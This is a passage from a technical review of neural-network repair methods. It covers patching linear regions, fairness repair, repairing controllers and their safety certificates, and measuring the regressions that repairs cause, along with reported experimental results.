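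where $K$ is at least as large as $|p|$ anywhere in the input space. On the piece, $g = 1$ and the formula reduces to $p$. Where $g = 0$, neither ReLU is active and the patch is zero. The input (0.1, 0.9), for example, lies well outside the piece, so its output remains 0.9. The narrow strip keeps the repaired network continuous, unlike a decoupled one.

Such a patch always exists, because a linear correction can move the piece's outputs anywhere. Fu and Li also prove that, for large enough $\gamma$, the patch does not make any previously correct piece incorrect. But they leave finding such a value to future work, so an engineer who chooses $\gamma$ still needs a verifier to check the strip.

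A piece with hundreds of inputs can have far too many corners to list. REASSURE avoids listing them with a standard result about linear programs. If the piece is the set where $Ax \le b$, then $c \cdot x \le t$ holds on all of it exactly when there is a vector $\lambda \ge 0$ with

$$A^\top \lambda = c \quad \text{and} \quad b^\top \lambda \le t.$$

The entries of $\lambda$ are the multipliers that combine the inequalities defining the piece into the required inequality. The unknowns $c$, $t$ and $\lambda$ appear only linearly, so the solver can find the correction and its proof together. REASSURE can therefore repair a piece in the 784-dimensional space of digit images.

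Fu and Li used a separate tool to find all 87 linear regions where a simplified collision-avoidance network, with three inputs and 125 ReLUs, violated one rule. REASSURE patched them in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so the 87 patches added about 5,700 parameters to a network that originally had roughly 3,000.

The repair still depends on which pieces the verifier found, though no longer on which point it found in each. On a digit classifier, Fu and Li took misclassified images from the test set and patched the pieces that contained them. Correcting 10, 20, 50 and 100 images raised test accuracy from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0% respectively. If the test set was the standard one of 10,000 images, these gains match the number of images patched, so the patches corrected hardly any other errors.

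Patches that start at the network's input become too large when the images are large. For a version of the AlexNet image classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li therefore attached the patch near the end of the network, where there are far fewer neurons than pixels. The patches added about 500,000 parameters on average, roughly a thousandth of what they would have added at the input. REASSURE corrected all 50 chosen photographs, and accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3%. Such a patch is local only in terms of the network's internal features, so it can affect photographs that look quite different from the one it corrects.

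### Patching the whole box around an image

Local robustness covers every image in a box, and that box can cross a vast number of linear pieces. Chi and colleagues measured how much point and piece repairs achieve there. They attacked 200 digit images with PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and gave each repair tool one adversarial example per image. They then tested ten other adversarial examples from each box, and finally attacked the repaired networks afresh with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. These are the results for a convolutional network:

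| Tool | Given examples corrected | Other examples corrected | Images that withstood the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN | 100% | 73.2% | 0% |
| APRNN | 100% | 46.1% | 0.5% |
| REASSURE | 100% | 13.0% | 0% |
| TRADES | 91.5% | 96.5% | 62.0% |
| AdvRepair | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PRDNN, APRNN and REASSURE fixed every example they were given, as guaranteed, but a new attack still succeeded on nearly every image. TRADES, a form of adversarial training with no guarantee, protected far more of them. The gap was much smaller on ACAS Xu, where Chi and colleagues report that PRDNN and REASSURE also did well on 5,000 counterexamples to property 2 that they had not been given. A repair at 500 points tends to carry over to much more of the faulty region when a network has five inputs than when it has 784.

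AdvRepair, the tool of Chi and colleagues, attaches a separate patch to each box. If a hard-coded test finds that an input lies in the box, the system adds the patch's output to the network's. Each patch is a small network that the tool trains, not a formula it solves for. The training loss is an upper bound on how far any wrong class can outscore the right one anywhere in the box. Once this bound reaches zero, the patch is proven correct for the entire box. If training stalls, the tool splits the box and computes tighter bounds on the parts.

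This worked for nearly all the digit problems, with up to 1,000 boxes and no loss of accuracy. The exception was a small network with changes of up to 0.3, where AdvRepair corrected between 94% and 99.6% of the given examples. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the tool patches internal features and estimates their range by sampling images from the box. The samples may miss part of the range, so the tool cannot prove that these repairs work.

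The guarantee is also less impressive than it may seem, because a lookup table could provide it. Once the system has recognised that an input lies in a particular box, it could return the label stored for that box. This would satisfy the specification as long as boxes with different labels do not overlap. The repair should therefore be judged by how the system handles images outside the boxes.

For such an image, AdvRepair applies the ten patches whose original images have the same predicted label and the most similar outputs. Chi and colleagues report that one CIFAR-10 classifier then withstood attacks on 93.4% of test images, about the same as its accuracy without any attack. However, they choose the patches from the clean image and keep them for every altered version of it. A deployed system would receive only the altered image, and if the attack worked on the original network, the predicted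 label would already be wrong. Chi and colleagues suggest detecting such images and recovering their labels with a separate method, so the defence depends on how reliable that method is.

### Repairing with bounds on a region

A solver can also repair a region without listing its linear pieces if it has bounds on what the earlier layers can produce there. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for networks that make yes-or-no decisions about people. Its specification requires a decision to stay the same when only protected attributes such as gender, race or age change, but does not determine which decision is right. One example of a counterexample is a person who would get a different decision at another age.

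The repair tool ProF first trains the earlier layers so that a person's internal features vary less when the protected attributes change. It then solves for the smallest change to the last layer such that, for each person in a repair set, either the lowest possible output is at least zero or the highest is below zero. ProF chooses between these two conditions with a variable that must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program could not include such a choice.

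The size of the repair depends on how tight the bounds are. In an example from Ma and colleagues,

$$y = 1 - 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 6x_2) - 0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 6x_2),$$

where $x_1$ is a protected attribute between 0 and 8, and $x_2$ may vary between −1 and 1. The output is 0.2 at (4, 0) but −0.6 at (8, 1), so the decision changes. Separate intervals allow each ReLU to reach 14, and the output would then be −1.8. No input makes both equal 14 at once, so this is a spurious counterexample. A repair that excludes it must change the two weights by a total of about 0.129.

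ProF instead tracks how both neurons depend on the inputs. Its bounds imply that the two ReLUs add up to at most 19.6, not 28, so a total change of about 0.098 is enough. The true maximum is 16, for which a change of 0.075 would be enough. Loose bounds never invalidate the proof, but they make the solver change the network more than necessary. To keep the problem linear, ProF uses the same result about multipliers as REASSURE.

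Ma and colleagues tested ProF on four datasets about income, credit, bank marketing and criminal reoffending, in nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Each repair set contained 100 people. Before repair, the network treated an average of 9.2% of them unfairly by this definition, and ProF provably reduced this to zero in all nine cases. The best competing method, GRFT, left 2.8% treated unfairly.

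On the full datasets, ProF reduced the average share of people whose decision depended on a protected attribute from 10.56% to 0.43%, or by 95.93%. GRFT reduced it to 3.02%, or by 71.44%. ProF took 18 seconds on average, compared with about one second for GRFT, but it lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for GRFT. When two attributes could change at once, ProF still removed all unfairness from the repair sets and 93% of it from the full datasets.

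The proofs cover only the 100 people in each repair set and everyone who counts as similar to them. The 95.93% was measured rather than proved, and some of it probably comes from training the earlier layers. Results also vary from case to case. In the income dataset of 48,842 entries, 1.48% of people still received a decision that depended on their race after repair with ProF, compared with 0.64% after GRFT.

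## Repairing learned controllers and their safety certificates

A classifier gives one output for one input, so a counterexample shows directly where the error is. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the network's next input, so the action that causes a violation may come many steps before it.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and its controller chooses an action once a second:

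| Distance to obstacle | Speed | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 m/s | Keep going |
| 30 m | 20 m/s | Full braking |
| 12.5 m | 15 m/s | Full braking |
| 0 m | 10 m/s | (collision) |

At 20 m/s the car needs $20^2 / (2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop, so a collision is certain once it is 30 metres from the obstacle. Both braking actions were the best available, so a repair tool that examines only those steps has nothing to correct. The controller should have braked at 50 metres, where full braking would have stopped the car 10 metres short of the obstacle. States from which every sequence of actions ends in a violation, such as 30 metres at 20 m/s, form the losing set.

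Even so, training on counterexamples has worked comparatively well for controllers. The networks are often tiny and take only a few numbers as input, so a verifier can check them. Engineers also usually know the system's equations of motion and can use them to find the correct output, which is hard to find in other applications.

Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, trained networks to steer simulated cars and quadrotors along a fixed path. A falsifier takes a run that stays within the allowed distance of the path, finds where the vehicle comes closest to exceeding it, and works backwards to a starting point that should bring the vehicle closer still. Once a run exceeds the allowed distance, a model-predictive controller computes what the vehicle should have done. It uses the vehicle's equations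 of motion to simulate several steps ahead and chooses the best sequence of actions, which is reliable but slow. The network then trains on those actions, so nobody has to work out which single action caused the failure.

The method succeeded on 44 of 50 problems, with networks of fewer than three layers and ten neurons per layer. It stops when the falsifier finds no more failures within its budget, so it does not prove that none remain.

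### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

A certificate is a function of the system's state that reduces a question about whole trajectories to a question about single steps. Barrier certificates do this for safety. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, define a barrier certificate $B$ by three conditions:

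- $B(x) \le 0$ in every initial state,
- $B(x) > 0$ in every unsafe state, and
- $B(x') \le \lambda B(x)$ whenever the controller takes the system from a safe state $x$ to $x'$, for a fixed $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

$B$ starts at or below zero, and the third condition keeps it there after every step, so the system can never reach an unsafe state, where $B$ is positive.

For the car, let $B$ be the stopping distance minus the distance to the obstacle. $B$ is −10 at the start, 10 at the second step, and stays at 10 while the car brakes. With $\lambda = 1$, only the first step, where the controller made its mistake, violates the third condition. A suitable certificate can therefore locate the wrong action without a search through later steps. Such a function is hard to find when no simple formula for it is known.

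A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system is stable, meaning that it returns to a resting state, such as a pendulum balanced upright. Like the height of a ball rolling into a bowl, $V$ must be zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and always decreasing as the system moves. If the motion follows $dx/dt = f(x)$, the last condition is $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) < 0$.

One of the test systems in *Hyperlyve* shows why this can be difficult. Its state is a pair $(x, y)$ that moves according to

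$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x + xy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y.$$

The system is stable and always returns to (0, 0). An obvious candidate for a certificate is $V = x^2 + y^2$, which changes at the rate $2x^2(y-1) - 2y^2$. At (3, 2) this rate is 10, so $V$ is rising and (3, 2) is a counterexample. Since the system is stable, the fault is in the certificate. No polynomial can certify stability over the whole plane, but $V = \ln(1 + x^2) + y^2$ does, and at (3, 2) it falls at a rate of 6.2. Neural networks can represent many more shapes than polynomials of a fixed degree, which is one reason to use them as certificates.

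Engineers usually check the Lyapunov conditions only inside a box around the resting state. A trajectory can still leave the box, and the conditions may fail outside it. But if the set where $V \le c$ lies entirely inside the box, a trajectory that starts in this set can never leave it, because leaving would require $V$ to increase. The set is then part of the region of attraction, the states from which the system is certain to return to rest.

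### Training a certificate on its own counterexamples

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. The loss for a state $x$ is

$$\max(0, -V(x)) + \max(0, \nabla V(x) \cdot f(x)) + V(0)^2,$$

where $f$ includes the controller's actions. This loss measures how far $V$ is from meeting the conditions, so the counterexamples need no labels. The controller starts from a standard design, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which is reliable only near the resting state. After training on sampled states, the SMT solver dReal searches for a state that violates the conditions. The loop adds the states it finds to the training set and repeats until the solver proves that there are none.

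dReal tolerates a small numerical error, so it can return spurious counterexamples, but it never misses a real one. The search also leaves out a tiny ball around the resting state, where $V$ changes too little for reliable arithmetic.

The procedure took 430 iterations for an inverted pendulum, which has two state variables, with 25.5 seconds of training and 0.6 seconds of searching for counterexamples. A two-link balancing robot with four state variables took 4,000 iterations, with 6,000 seconds of training and 458 seconds of searching. The regions of attraction were 300% to 600% larger than with LQR. Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the conditions for the balancing robot and for a hovering aircraft with six state variables to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the proofs for those two systems establish a slightly weaker result.

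Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017) had earlier used a counterexample loop to find polynomial Lyapunov functions instead of neural networks, in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*. Each counterexample eliminates some of the remaining candidates, and they proved that the search converges, which is not guaranteed when training a network by gradient descent.

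The loop in *Hyperlyve* (November 2026) uses a ReLU network $V$ as the Lyapunov function. Its verifier lists every piece of the state space on which $V$ is linear. Checking the corners of each piece is then enough to show that $V$ is positive everywhere except at the resting state. The gradient of $V$ is constant on each piece, so the condition that $V$ decreases over time is nonlinear only because of the equations of motion. The verifier checks this condition by branch and bound, using the exact equations, and returns a counterexample from every piece that fails. The loop then moves each violation of the decrease condition to the worst nearby point before adding it to the training data.

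| System | State variables | Linear pieces | Time for the whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 37 | 11 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 10,868 | 43 s |
| Two-link robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | 3,010 | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic spreading through a network | 10 | 107 | 77 s |

The robot arm took about 40 times as long as the epidemic model, though it has fewer than half as many variables. Complicated equations of motion can therefore affect running time more than the number of variables does, at least up to ten variables. FOSSIL, an older tool, reached the one-hour limit on the epidemic model when it had eight or more variables.

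Counterexamples also become harder to find as the loop progresses. An early candidate for the robot arm had counterexamples in 545 pieces, and each of three verifiers found its first one in under three seconds. A later candidate had a counterexample in only one piece. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 3,160 seconds and the third verifier timed out. A loop that used only a quick falsifier might have missed this counterexample and accepted a faulty certificate.

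Hyperlyve leaves the controller unchanged. If its loop fails, the controller may be unstable, or training may simply not have found a certificate that exists. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train both networks, as Chang and colleagues did, but build some of the conditions into the certificate. One of their designs is

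$$V(x) = \tfrac12 \lVert G(x) - G(0) \rVert^2,$$

where the structure of the network $G$ ensures that different states always give different outputs. $V$ is then zero at rest and positive everywhere else, whatever the weights, so counterexamples can violate only the decrease condition.

They feed states from both a gradient attack and a mixed-integer verifier back into training. Training from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate LQR, then fit the certificate to that controller, and finally train the two together. Their experiments cover only a pendulum and a path-tracking vehicle, and they leave a small neighbourhood of the resting state unverified. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) replaces verifiers with a gradient search for counterexamples. Training then takes less computation but no longer yields a proof.

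### Tracing a violation back to an earlier action

ReachECO, the repair tool of Kresse and colleagues, needs no certificate and searches for the responsible action directly. The experiments use differentiable weightless controllers, which take one fixed action in each box-shaped cell of the state space. Engineers train them by gradient descent but can then run them as a circuit of small lookup tables. The repair proceeds as follows:

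1. Starting from boxes that cover all initial states, the tool computes boxes containing every state the system could reach at the next control step, and every state it could pass through on the way.
2. If a box could lead to an unsafe state or a known losing state, the tool tries other actions there.
3. If none of them works, the tool goes back to the box one step earlier and looks for an action that allows two safe steps, then three, and so on.
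4. It stores all the safe alternatives it finds as a constraint. A solver then chooses one action per cell to satisfy the constraints from every failure so far, with a preference for small changes.
5. If two constraints require different actions in the same cell, the tool goes back further and looks for another solution.
6. The forward check resumes from the earliest step that the repair affects, because a new action changes which states the system reaches later.

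In the car example, the tool would find the failure at 12.5 metres, go back to 30 metres, find no solution there either, and then change the action at 50 metres. If it proves along the way that a state is losing, it records this and treats any later path into that state as a failure. Step 3 is harder in general than in this example, because one box can lead to several others in different cells, and the tool must find a safe action for every one of them.

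The repaired circuit adds a stored correction to the output in the changed cells and zero everywhere else, so the controller's actions in the unchanged cells stay the same. The system may still behave differently, since a changed action can take it to different states.

Kresse and colleagues prove three properties of the procedure. First, it is sound, so if it returns a controller, no trajectory from the initial states becomes unsafe within the number of steps checked. Second, this guarantee extends to all future time if the newly reached boxes all lie inside those from the previous step. Third, the procedure terminates if the solver finds a joint solution whenever one exists.

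The third property is completeness relative to the abstraction. If the tool tries every action, it will return a safe controller whenever some choice of actions for the cells passes its box-based check from all initial states. But the boxes contain states that the real system cannot reach, so the check can reject safe controllers, and the tool may return "unknown" even though one exists. Kresse and colleagues call exhaustive search "largely aspirational", and their experiments try only a few actions. The tool is still guaranteed to find a repair that passes the check if one exists among the actions it searches.

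In the first of three test tasks, a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle ahead, and the state is just the distance and relative speed. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe for all time. In a smaller version of the task, repair took 163 seconds on average if the tool did not store losing states, 29 seconds if it did, and 3 seconds if it was given the exact losing set in advance. In the full version, repair took 19 seconds without the losing set being given in advance, but the tool tried only full braking as an alternative action. A larger choice of actions made the search infeasible.

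Given the exact losing set, ReachECO took 2 seconds on the full task and changed 8.2% of the controller's actions. Retraining the same controllers on their failures took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%. Without the losing set, retraining with reinforcement learning never produced a controller that was safe in every test. REASSURE's patches changed only 1.2% of an ordinary ReLU controller's actions, but the verifier did not support the patched network, so nobody could prove that the car was safe.

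The second task is a docking manoeuvre that takes more than 850 control steps to verify. ReachECO certified three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes each. One needed no changes and another needed changes in 5 cells. The third, which had been safe in only 75.9% of test runs, needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of its total.

In the third task, a car must steer between two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 test runs, but the forward check failed at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the new controller passed. The test runs almost never entered some of these cells. Those cells may contain rare failures that sampling missed, or their counterexamples may be spurious, caused only by the oversized boxes. ReachECO changes the cells in both cases, so it may alter behaviour that was already correct. CEGAR instead responds to a spurious counterexample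 by refining the model.

### Repairing a certificate around a new obstacle

A system can also become unsafe because its surroundings change. If a new obstacle appears in a mine where a robot works, for example, neither the controller nor its barrier certificate takes the obstacle into account. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle and a margin of space beside it. Outside the box, the robot keeps its old controller and certificate. Inside, the tool looks for a new certificate in three stages:

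1. It keeps the controller and the hidden layers of an existing certificate, and solves a linear program for new weights in the last layer.
2. If no weights satisfy all the conditions, it also adjusts the controller, using the remaining violation as the training loss.
3. If that fails too, it retrains both networks, but only for states inside the box.

A final check covers trajectories that enter or leave the box, because the values of the two certificates must fit together where the system switches between them.

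In the first two stages, the tool imposes the conditions on a grid of points, with a margin, so it needs no loop of counterexamples. Suppose a quantity must not exceed zero, it changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and every state is within 0.05 of a grid point. If the quantity is at most −0.1 at every grid point, it cannot exceed zero anywhere. Meeting the conditions with a margin at finitely many points can thus guarantee them over a whole region, which ordinary training on counterexamples cannot do. The method needs a reliable limit on how fast the quantity changes, and a loose limit requires a finer grid or a larger margin.

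Lv and colleagues added obstacles one at a time to four small simulated systems and compared their method with retraining everything. "Failed" means that retraining did not succeed within 7,200 seconds.

| System | Full retraining, obstacle 1 | Full retraining, obstacles 2 and 3 | Local repair, obstacle 1 | Local repair, obstacle 2 | Local repair, obstacle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | Failed | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
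| B2 | 1,310 s | Failed | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | Failed | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | Failed | Failed | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

They report that local repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining, but this average covers only the three cases where retraining succeeded, with ratios of about 22, 26 and 3.5. In Mountain Car and Pendulum, the first obstacle took longest because the tool had to retrain inside the box. For later obstacles, it could reuse the certificate from the previous repair, and the linear program was enough. When it started from the original certificate instead, the first two stages failed every time on these two systems.

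The size of the box also matters. At 60% of the default margin, the first two stages found no certificate for Mountain Car or Pendulum, and at 140% the tool had to retrain again. After five obstacles, the controllers earned 16.2% less reward on average than the original controllers, which did not have to avoid these obstacles.

### Dimension, controller type and unknown dynamics

All these methods need much more computation as the number of state variables grows. With 100 grid points along each axis, two variables give 10,000 points and six give a trillion. ReachECO avoids some of this computation by examining only the cells that the system might reach, but Kresse and colleagues call higher-dimensional systems the most important challenge for future work. The search also becomes slow when the wrong action lies many steps back. In the car-following task, the full version required searches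 at least 11 steps deep unless part of the losing set was known.

ReachECO cannot repair an ordinary neural controller, because such a network has no cells with a constant action. An engineer has to choose a suitable type of controller before training, so the method does not help with ordinary controllers already in use. This choice may reduce performance only slightly, since Kresse and colleagues cite earlier results in which weightless controllers did about as well as conventional networks at controlling a simulated humanoid. The method of Lv and colleagues can work with ordinary networks, although its linear program changes only the last layer of the certificate.

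The proofs also depend on the equations of motion. If the real vehicle brakes less strongly than the model assumes, a certificate for the model may not hold for the vehicle. In *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024) replace the equations with a second network trained to predict the consequences of an action. In a simulated hospital, this network predicted collisions one step ahead from a robot's distance sensors. Repair raised the share of trips on which the robot reached its goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of safe samples from 74.4% to 97.8%.

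The repair needed three hours of simulation. Two reinforcement learning methods needed 18 to 33 hours to reach the goal on 90% to 97% of trips, but more than 99% of their samples were safe. Majd and colleagues check safety only on the training samples, and the predictions may be wrong. A prediction one step ahead would also have missed the mistake in the car example, because the car was still 30 metres from the obstacle a second later.

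Many robots now use networks far larger than any in these experiments. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that the complexity that made learned robot controllers capable also makes it harder to establish confidence in them.

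## What a repair changes in the rest of the network

A weight change that corrects one input also shifts the network's output on others, for better or worse.

Suppose the last layer of a classifier multiplies two hidden values by the weights 1 and −1 and adds the results. The network chooses class A if this score is positive and class B if it is negative. An image with the hidden values (1, 2) scores −1 but belongs to class A. Changing the weights to 1.25 and −0.5 corrects it, and also changes the scores of two other images:

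| Hidden values | Score before | Score after | Chosen class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −1 | 0.25 | B, then A |
| (2, 3) | −1 | 1 | B, then A |
| (1, 4) | −3 | −0.75 | B both times |

If the image with the values (2, 3) also belongs to class A, the repair has generalised to it. If it belongs to class B, the repair has caused a regression, because the network used to classify it correctly. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so a repair tool cannot distinguish them without the correct label. The third image keeps its class only because its score was further from zero, so inputs close to the boundary between two classes are most at risk of changing class.

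### Counting repairs and regressions

Accuracy alone can hide regressions. Suppose a repair has this effect on 1,000 test images:

| | Correct after repair | Wrong after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before repair | 880 | 20 |
| Wrong before repair | 40 | 60 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, although the repaired network makes 20 mistakes that the original did not. Three other measures separate the gains from the losses:

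- The repair rate is the share of the original mistakes that the repair corrects, here 40 of 100, or 40%.
- The break rate is the share of originally correct inputs that become wrong, here 20 of 900, or 2.2%.
- The negative flip rate, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses, is the number of regressions divided by all test inputs, here 2%.

Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) point out in *NeuRecover* that the repair rate and the break rate have different denominators. In this example, 1% of the mistakes is one image and 1% of the correct inputs is nine, so accuracy rises only if the repair rate is more than nine times the break rate.

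A repair should also correct similar faults the engineer has not yet found. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (2022) defines good generalisation as fixing future cases where the network would have made the same type of mistake. To measure this, researchers need faults the repair tool did not use. For robustness, they often report the attack success rate, the share of test images for which an attack finds an adversarial example.

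### Sixteen repair methods on five networks

Papers on repair often use different networks and measures, and some use test images for the repair itself, which makes their results look better than they are. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods under one protocol, with one set of images for the repair, a validation set for choosing the best repaired network, and a separate test set for measuring the result. It ran each method three times on each of five image classifiers, from an eight-layer network for handwritten digits (MNIST) to a 249-layer network for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

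Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network. Two work on particular layers, and one of these, REASSURE, adds patches. The other eight look for the neurons responsible for the mistakes and change only those neurons' weights.

| | Whole network | Layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable results | 25 of 30 | 6 of 10 | 32 of 40 |
| Mean relative change in accuracy | +0.17% | −0.50% | −1.01% |
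| Mean repair rate | 14.82% | 5.99% | 7.32% |
| Mean negative flip rate | 1.94% | 0.94% | 1.72% |

(The printed formula divides repairs by all test inputs, but the reported values make sense only as a share of the mistakes. One method has a repair rate above 70% on the digit network, which misclassified only 2.1% of its test images.)

The average for whole-network methods looks better than it should because You and colleagues left out five cases in which these methods lowered accuracy by more than 10%, classing them as "corrupted". If the average is a plain mean, counting each of those cases as a loss of just 10% would change it from +0.17% to about −1.5%. The averages for layers come from only two methods and six results.

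Fourteen methods worked on the digit network, but only nine worked on the ImageNet network. Three corrupted the ImageNet network, one ran out of memory, and the remaining three could not handle the network's structure or needed saved versions from earlier in training. Apricot, which trains 20 versions of a network on less data and uses them to decide how to adjust the original's weights, corrected more than 70% of the mistakes on digits. It corrected 2.6% on an 18-layer ResNet classifier and was among the three methods that corrupted the ImageNet network. Only 11 of the 63 usable results corrected more than 5% of the mistakes without lowering accuracy, and ten of those came from whole-network methods.

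### Accuracy, robustness and fairness can move apart

HUDD, one of the whole-network methods, comes closest to training on counterexamples. It groups the images a network misclassifies, selects similar ones from the repair set, and retrains the network on them. You et al. tested it on a version of CIFAR-10 that mixes colour and grey images. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to about 69%, but the network began misclassifying 6.6% of the test images. The attack success rate also rose, from about 72% to 78%, and the difference in treatment between colour and grey images grew by 7%.

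HUDD made all five networks less robust. You et al. suggest that it overfits to a small number of failing images, which would fit Huang et al.'s concern about bias. But You et al. did not test that explanation or check whether the new weaknesses lay near the images used for retraining.

Other methods had mixed effects. On the digit network, Apricot reduced the attack success rate by 70%, to 23%, but on a face classifier it increased the rate by 7%. INNER, which changes selected neurons, reduced unfairness between racial groups on the face classifier by 34%, but on the digit network it raised the attack success rate from about 81% to 99.7%. GenMuNN caused no regressions on four of the networks, but it corrected none of their mistakes. No method was in the best group for all of repair, accuracy, robustness, fairness and regressions.

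You and colleagues also tried combining the predictions of the original and repaired networks, for example by averaging their confidence in each class. In the case they analysed in detail, this reduced the side effects while keeping accuracy fairly high. However, it requires running both networks and does not remove the cause of the side effects.

Attack success rate, like accuracy, is an average, so it can improve overall while the network gets worse on some inputs. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, compared seven published CIFAR-10 classifiers, generating new attacks against each one. For between about 2% and 6% of the test images, the attack failed against a less robust classifier but succeeded against the more robust one that replaced it.

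Angioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the new classifiers to agree with the old ones wherever the old ones had been right. Across ten replacements, this lowered the negative flip rate by 1.6 percentage points on average, but raised the share of images that lost their robustness by 11 points. The method trains only on unaltered images, so its loss does not penalise new adversarial examples. Combining adversarial training with a similar penalty kept average robustness almost unchanged, but reduced the share of images that lost their robustness by only 0.18 points.

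### Trying to repair without regressions

In safety-critical work, engineers may have to investigate every known failure and explain why it is acceptable. Each regression adds to that work, even if overall accuracy improves. Tokui and colleagues designed NeuRecover for this situation. It looks for images that the network classified correctly late in training and then got wrong again. It selects weights that changed a lot over that period and affect how the network classifies those images, excludes weights that helped with newly learned images, and searches for better values for the rest.

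One of their tests was to stop a CIFAR-10 classifier from mistaking cats for dogs. They compared NeuRecover with Arachne, an earlier tool that selects weights by looking only at failing images, and with retraining on additional data:

| Method | Cat-as-dog mistakes corrected | Break rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 4.6% | 0.5% | +0.3 points |
| Arachne | 33.2% | 3.7% | −1.0 points |
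| Retraining | 17.3% | 4.9% | +1.2 points |

NeuRecover had by far the lowest break rate, but it corrected only about 16 of the 339 targeted mistakes and introduced about 40 new ones. Its small gain in accuracy came from other mistakes it happened to correct. Retraining caused what Tokui and colleagues call a "shuffling effect", with many improvements and regressions at the same time, even within one class. Some of this shuffling may have little to do with the repair data, because they retrained the network from scratch, and separate training runs rarely produce the same mistakes.

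Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to eliminate all regressions. They used a simplified NeuRecover on a Fujitsu network that sorts images of cars into seven classes. One task was to improve its results on partly hidden cars, and another on cars seen from the front or back. They ran each of 66 combinations of settings ten times. Some settings gave a candidate repair a score of zero if it caused any regression among the sampled images.

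Nakagawa and colleagues found settings that avoided regressions for front and back views, but not for partly hidden cars, which vary more. When they required no regressions on either the training or the test images, the tool typically corrected at most one mistake. Some repairs left the weights almost unchanged. These results are best cases, because the team chose the settings with the fewest regressions on the test images, and an engineer repairing a network in use would not know those settings beforehand.

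When Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the number of correctly classified images used in the search from 500 to 1,000, regressions increased. They attribute this to the scoring formula, which uses the share of images that stay correct, so each regression counted half as much.

### The case for small edits

Small edits have worked better where a written rule determines the right answer. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained small networks to decide whether a radiotherapy request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. They planted flaws in 18 networks with 433 parameters each, then gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the weights and the clinical rules. It identified and repaired the flaw in 16 of the networks, changing a median of three parameters. On about 420,000 test requests, 14 repairs caused no regressions,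 and the other two caused 2 and 18.

In an earlier trial on four similar networks, the edits changed 12 neurons, 11 of which had been active on fewer than 3% of requests. Few other decisions depended on those neurons, so the edits had little effect on the rest of the network. Fine-tuning with the original training schedule also repaired all 18 networks and caused a median of only three regressions, though one run caused 114. It changed nearly every parameter, whereas an engineer can read and check an edit that changes only three.

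Even a small edit can make many correct decisions wrong. Claude wrongly reported a fault in one healthy network, and its two-parameter "repair" made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Some successful repairs used very large weights, and every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed when the network ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use for speed. In most of these cases, the score became undefined and the network sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist.

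For larger networks, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, estimate how much each neuron contributes to a fault and adjust only the most suspicious ones. On two image classifiers, this reduced attack success by 95% and 99.8%, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. APRNN, which guarantees its repairs, lowered accuracy by up to 34% in the same tests. But Sun and colleagues tested their repairs on stored adversarial examples from a simple one-step attack on the original network, and a new attack on the repaired network could succeed much more often. *DeepProv* (2025) reports that repairs aimed at one attack work best against that attack and help only partly against others. Sun and colleagues also measured side effects by overall accuracy, which does not show how many images the network classified correctly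 before the repair but misclassifies after it.

### Misclassified images and formal specifications

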